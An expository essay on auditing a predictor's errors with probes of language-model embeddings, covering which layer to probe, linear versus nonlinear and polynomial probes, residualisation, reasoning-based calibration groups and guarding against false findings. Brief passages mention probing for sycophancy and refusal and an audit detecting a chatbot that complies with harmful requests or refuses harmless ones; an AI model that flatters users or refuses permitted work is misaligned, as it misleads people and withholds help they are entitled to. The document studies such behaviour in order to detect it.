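In pretraining, a middle-layer vector affects the loss through the later layers at its own position and through later tokens that attend to it. The last layer's vector feeds only the output matrix, so it affects only the prediction of the next token. Suppose a message ends "You have charged me twice. Kind regards,". A name probably comes next, whether or not the message is a complaint. A middle layer may hold a complaint feature that helps to predict a later reply, but the loss does nothing to preserve that feature in the last layer, where the same directions can distinguish possible names. Because transformers are injective, the last-layer embedding still determines whether the message is a complaint, though perhaps not through a linear function.

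Full training makes next-token errors uncorrelated with the last-layer embedding on text like the training data, but they may still be correlated with embeddings from earlier layers. This is another reason to probe earlier layers when auditing those errors.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several kinds of language model on 32 tasks of classifying, clustering or reranking texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Someone who has to choose a layer in advance would probably gain a little less, because the best of many layers scores highest partly by luck.

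Skean and colleagues attribute this to compression. Let pᵢ be the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. The entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is low when a few directions account for most of this total. In models that process their input from left to right, the entropy changes sharply in the middle layers, where they think the network keeps useful features and discards noise. The change is milder in BERT, but left-to-right image models show the same pattern as left-to-right language models, so the training objective seems to matter more than the type of data.

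Compression can't fully explain how linear probes behave. If two directions have 0.99 and 0.01 of the variance, the entropy is 0.06. Multiplying the second coordinate by ten raises the entropy to about 0.69, but a linear probe can still represent exactly the same functions. Compression can still affect clustering or a probe with a ridge penalty.

The studies that Lee and colleagues collected mostly found that probes reach their best performance around the middle layers. Probes for sentiment and political perspective did best in middle layers, and probes for dates and places stopped improving about halfway through. A study of six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, got its best results at the 15th of 28 layers. Reports of spirals and other nonlinear shapes came most often from the last layer. But scanning the layers with a linear probe can find only what some layer represents linearly.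 One study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B found a linear map from countries to capitals, which often occur together in the training text, but none from companies to their chief executives.

The best layer can be near the start of the model rather than in the middle. Hai and Li scanned every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT for their demographic markers. With a marker in every sentence, the AUC was close to 1 at every layer. With markers in 30% of sentences, the last layer was never the best, and using the best layer instead raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060. The best layer was the first or second in five of the eight combinations of model and attribute. This makes sense for single-word markers, since a word's identity is easiest to read in the early layers.

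Every layer separated the marked sentences almost perfectly, so a good linear function existed at every layer. The gains at 30% must therefore come mainly from lower estimation error, plus some luck in picking the best of a dozen layers. They are weak evidence that auditing another layer would detect a kind of error that an audit of the last layer misses. The middle-layer results for sentiment and behaviour are more relevant to that question.

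### Straight lines through a curved surface

The alternative is to keep the embedding and allow richer functions of it, such as products of coordinates, kernels, small neural networks or decision trees. How much more they can detect depends on how the embeddings are arranged.

Suppose the embeddings lie close to a sphere of radius R, with the positive cases clustered around one point and the negative cases around another. The two points are a distance r apart along the surface. A linear probe depends on their straight-line distance through the sphere:

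c = 2R sin(r/2R)

This can't exceed the diameter, 2R, however far apart the points are on the surface. Let σ be the standard deviation of each cluster along the straight line. If the scores are normally distributed, the score of a random positive minus that of a random negative has mean c and standard deviation √2σ. The highest possible linear AUC is therefore Φ(c/(√2σ)), which is at most Φ(√2R/σ). Hai and Li prove this for clusters that spread only a little along the surface. With R = σ = 1:

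| Distance along the surface | Straight-line distance | Best linear AUC | AUC if the surface were flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.883 | 0.921 |
| 3.14 (opposite points) | 2.00 | 0.921 | 0.987 |

Hai and Li tested whether nonlinear probes could recover the gap between the last two columns, using a kernel classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer on artificial spheres. Wherever the gap was larger than 0.02, neither did better than the linear probe. Even a detector that was given the true sphere, moved each point onto it and measured distances along the surface gained almost nothing (0.934 against 0.933 in one case).

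This is because the noise pushed points in every direction, which also blurred their positions along the surface. When this noise dominates, the two classes are round clusters of equal spread, for which a linear function is the best possible classifier. Hai and Li's own formula implies that there would be no loss if all the variation lay along the surface, although they suggest that a nonlinear method could recover the loss in that case. Along the straight line between the centres, such variation is multiplied by cos(r/2R), so it shrinks more than the distance between the centres does. The linear probe would therefore separate the clusters at least as well as on a flat surface.

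So curvature is a poor reason to use a nonlinear probe on two compact clusters. It matters more when one class occupies several separate regions, like the odd months on a circle, or surrounds the other class, as fake film-viewing profiles may do.

### Neutral texts and small samples

Richer functions can't undo dilution by neutral texts either, at least in Hai and Li's model. To see why, let v be the best linear score, measured from the midpoint between the two clusters, with s and α again the separation and the share of marked texts. The density of positive texts at v, divided by the density of negative ones, is

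[αe^(v/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α] / [αe^(−v/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α]

As v increases, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, so the ratio ranks texts in the same order as v. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other ranking has a higher AUC. The argument requires the neutral texts to be centred exactly halfway between the clusters. If they are off centre, a nonlinear method may have a slightly higher AUC.

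On real embeddings, the nonlinear methods did worse. Hai and Li compared them with the linear probe in 72 settings, covering six models, four attributes and three shares of marked texts, with 300 texts each. The median change in AUC was −0.068 for the kernel classifier and −0.015 for the neural network. The linear probe detected the signal in 69 settings, the network in 53 and the kernel classifier in 46. The network beat the linear probe's AUC by more than 0.005 in only four settings, three of them with BERT, and by at most 0.035.

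These tests measure the disadvantage of using a richer class when a linear function is enough. They couldn't have shown much benefit, because a linear probe separated the marked sentences perfectly in all six models. A richer class might help with an error such as −0.2ab, which isn't linear in a and b.

### When the linear signal has already gone

Nonlinear methods have a much larger advantage after the linear signal has been removed. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) studied scores used to evaluate language models' outputs. These scores often depend on surface features such as length or word choice. A common remedy, which they call residualisation, is to predict the score from these features by ridge regression and subtract the prediction.

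They then tested whether the adjusted score could still predict a yes-or-no flag that recorded a separate classifier's guess about the label from surface features alone. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a linear model using the adjusted score had an AUC of 0.44, but a random forest reached 0.83 and a small neural network 0.88. The random forest had reached only 0.58 before the adjustment, so the subtraction had made the flag easier for it to predict.

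| Adjusted score | Sentence pairs | Share with the flag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.10 to −0.50 | 319 | 93.1 |
| −0.50 to −0.15 | 878 | 26.0 |
| −0.15 to 0.15 | 196 | 26.5 |
| 0.15 to 0.50 | 532 | 88.3 |
| 0.50 to 1.10 | 475 | 34.5 |

Flagged pairs are common in two separate bands of the adjusted score, so no single threshold can pick them out. Weon and Kang trace this to the original score, which was below 0.05 or above 0.95 for over 93% of pairs. If the surface features predict 0.7, subtracting that prediction turns an original score of 0 into −0.7 and a score of 1 into 0.3. Both results indicate a confident prediction from the surface features. On three sets of questions with candidate answers, where the scores were not so close to 0 or 1, the random forest's AUC after the adjustment was only 0.51 to 0.60.

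All of these readers had only a single number, so the experiment doesn't show how much a nonlinear audit of an embedding would find. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports one result for an embedding, which had 4,096 coordinates. The researchers applied LEACE, which edits vectors so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen concept. Afterward, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.47 for the concept, but a neural network had 0.96. Much less signal remained in single scores. After linear adjustment, a nonlinear probe found a remaining signal in 7 of 13 tasks, and that signal explained between 2% and 11% of the variance.

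Correcting a predictor with a linear function of the embedding removes most of the linear signal from its errors, and so does training a classifier on the embedding. In both cases, the model is likely to pass a later linear test on the same embedding whether or not a nonlinear error remains, so a richer class is most worth using here.

### A principle for choosing nonlinear functions

There are infinitely many classes of nonlinear functions, and an auditor who tries enough of them will find a pattern in any dataset. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proposes two requirements that narrow the choice.

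The first requirement is that a class containing f(h) also contain f(Ah + t) for every invertible matrix A and shift t. Two models that always give the same output scores can have last-layer embeddings that differ by such a transformation, and the conclusion shouldn't depend on which model a researcher probes. The second requirement is that every member of the class be a weighted sum of a finite list of fixed functions, which keeps the class small. Lee and Kondor prove that the only classes of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, apart from the class containing only the zero function. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds the squares and pairwise products of the embedding's coordinates.

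With a single coordinate x, this is because a finite list closed under shifts can contain only polynomials, exponentials, sines and cosines, and products of these. But if eˣ is in the class, stretching the axis puts e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on in it too, and no finite list can produce them all. The same argument rules out sines and cosines.

Many popular classes of functions don't meet the first requirement. Decision trees and random forests depend on the choice of axes, and stretching one axis changes a Gaussian kernel. A probe that uses only a short list of selected products also depends on the axes. Lee and Kondor tested a probe limited to 50 terms. When they changed the axes but kept the same selection of terms, it did far worse than predicting the average. A probe with all the products could be rewritten exactly for the new axes.

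Using all the products is expensive, however. With 4,096 coordinates, a polynomial of degree 2 has about 8.4 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor therefore favour a product of two linear functions plus a third:

(u·h + p)(v·h + q) + w·h + b

This takes 12,291 numbers and can represent −0.2ab. It is independent of the axes but doesn't meet the second requirement, because the sum of two such products is usually not a single product. The same is true of small neural networks, whose first layer can absorb any A and t. The principle is therefore a better argument against trees and selected products than against small networks.

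One experiment tested whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on a product because both must be singular or both plural. Lee and Kondor fitted 30 linear probes for grammatical properties to each of the two words, and then trained a second predictor on the 60 resulting scores. The table gives its AUC for three sizes of the Pythia language model:

| Parameters | Linear | All products | One product |
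|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The version with all products fitted its training data almost perfectly but did worse on new pairs than the version with a single product. Starting from the 60 scores also helped, since methods that used the two words' full vectors scored 20 to 32 points lower than the single product. An auditor can do the same by first fitting linear probes for properties that might matter, such as language and topic, and then testing products of the probes' scores.

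A second test is closer to an audit of a chatbot. The goal was to detect when the chatbot either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. This kind of mismatch is an exclusive-or of two features, whether the request is harmful and whether the chatbot refuses. Using one score for the request's risk and one for refusal, a linear function reached an AUC of 0.906, and a single product reached 0.976.

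A polynomial of degree 2 is not always enough. Lee and Kondor placed points with alternating labels around a circle and found that separating 2N points requires a polynomial of degree N, and that lower degrees do no better than chance. Separating odd months from even ones, when the twelve months are arranged in a circle, therefore takes degree 6. Such a polynomial has only 28 coefficients if we know the circle's two coordinates and use only those, but more than 10¹⁸ if we use all 4,096 coordinates of the embedding.

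The argument from identical outputs holds exactly only for the last layer, which is often the wrong layer to audit. Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may have other symmetries, which could permit richer classes of functions.

### Groups based on written reasoning

An auditor can also define groups in advance and check the residual in each, instead of searching a class of functions. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) does this for the answers of Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some groups were defined by topic, and others by a second language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

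Their algorithm searches every combination of a group and a confidence level for the one with the largest squared gap between confidence and accuracy, multiplied by that combination's share of the answers. It replaces the confidence there with the actual accuracy and repeats the search. Each replacement lowers the squared error.

Grouping answers only by topic can hide errors that cancel out. After the algorithm had corrected for topics, 87 answers about computer security had a confidence between 70% and 80%. Their average confidence was 76.1%, close to their accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% for the 34 answers whose reasoning had considered several plausible options and 90.6% for the other 53.

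The table gives the squared error on new answers from four sets of questions:

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one correction per level) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the error by 4.5% to 15.0%. Correcting with reasoning groups alone also calibrated confidence better within topics than correcting without groups, although the algorithm was not given the topics.

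The improvement came from new information, since the topic groups described only the question, so it isn't evidence that a richer function of the question's embedding would have found the same errors. Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the error only if they add information about it that the existing groups lack, and note that even then an improvement isn't guaranteed. Their method also needs labelled answers that represent the intended use, and each corrected predictor worked best on the set of questions it was fitted to.

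### What the extra reach costs

The table compares the options for an embedding with 4,096 coordinates. The third column shows whether each option could detect the error −0.2ab, given enough labelled texts.

| Class | Numbers to fit | Finds −0.2ab? | Fitting problem | What the auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 | no | convex | one direction |
| One product plus a linear part | 12,291 | yes | not convex | three directions |
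| All products of two coordinates | 8.4 million | yes | convex | too many coefficients to read |
| Gaussian kernel with ridge penalty | one per labelled text | yes | convex | similarity to labelled texts |
| Network with 100 hidden units | about 410,000 | yes | not convex | little |
| Decision tree | a few splits | sometimes | step-by-step search | explicit rules |
| Groups defined in advance | one average per group | if the groups combine a and b | none | named groups |

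The tree has trouble because training usually picks each split for its immediate benefit. In the complaint example, neither a nor b is useful alone, so the first split that looks useful may be on an irrelevant coordinate. Training never finds the single product if u, v, p and q all start at zero, which is the same problem as in the fine-tuning example.

Running more tests makes a false finding more likely. In Hai and Li's simulations with no real signal, 24 uncorrected tests together produced at least one false alarm between 83% and 95% of the time. Cross-validation contributed to this by making each test slightly too lenient. After they corrected for both the number of tests and this leniency, the rate fell to 3% or less.

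Testing several layers also requires more texts. An auditor who tests all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B can keep the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% by allowing each test a chance of 5%/32. To detect the same AUC 80% of the time, each test then needs about 2.3 times as many texts as a test of a single layer. Choosing a layer on half of the texts and testing it on the other half requires only twice as many, provided the first half leads to a good choice.

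### Choosing the class in advance

An auditor can avoid most of these false findings by settling the layer and the class before looking at the audit's residuals. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. List the errors that would matter and how large they would have to be. If they concern groups that the auditor can name, test those groups directly, because a test with few relevant features needs less data.
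2. Choose the layer and the pooling rule on other labelled texts, ideally from a similar task. If there are none, set aside part of the audit sample for this.
3. Plant errors of the listed kinds in the predictor's outputs on those other texts, including some that depend on two features at once. Fit each candidate class with as many labels as the audit will have, and keep the smallest class that reliably finds the planted errors.
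4. Divide the false-alarm rate between the tests. For example, a linear test could have 4% and a test with one product 1%.
5. Record the embedding, class, penalty, data split and threshold before computing any residuals. For one of their replications, Weon and Kang fixed the whole analysis before scoring 8,000 candidate sentences, and then ran it once. They also kept an earlier threshold after it had rejected two cases in which the adjustment turned out to help, since a threshold changed after the fact is no longer fixed in advance.
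6. Keep all texts that belong to the same question on one side of the split, and run each test once. When Weon and Kang split one dataset by sentence, the correlation left after their adjustment was 0.047, just under their limit of 0.05. Splitting by question raised it to 0.139, and they withdrew the claim that the adjustment had removed it.

An auditor can still explore other layers and classes afterwards, but anything that turns up needs a test on fresh labels.
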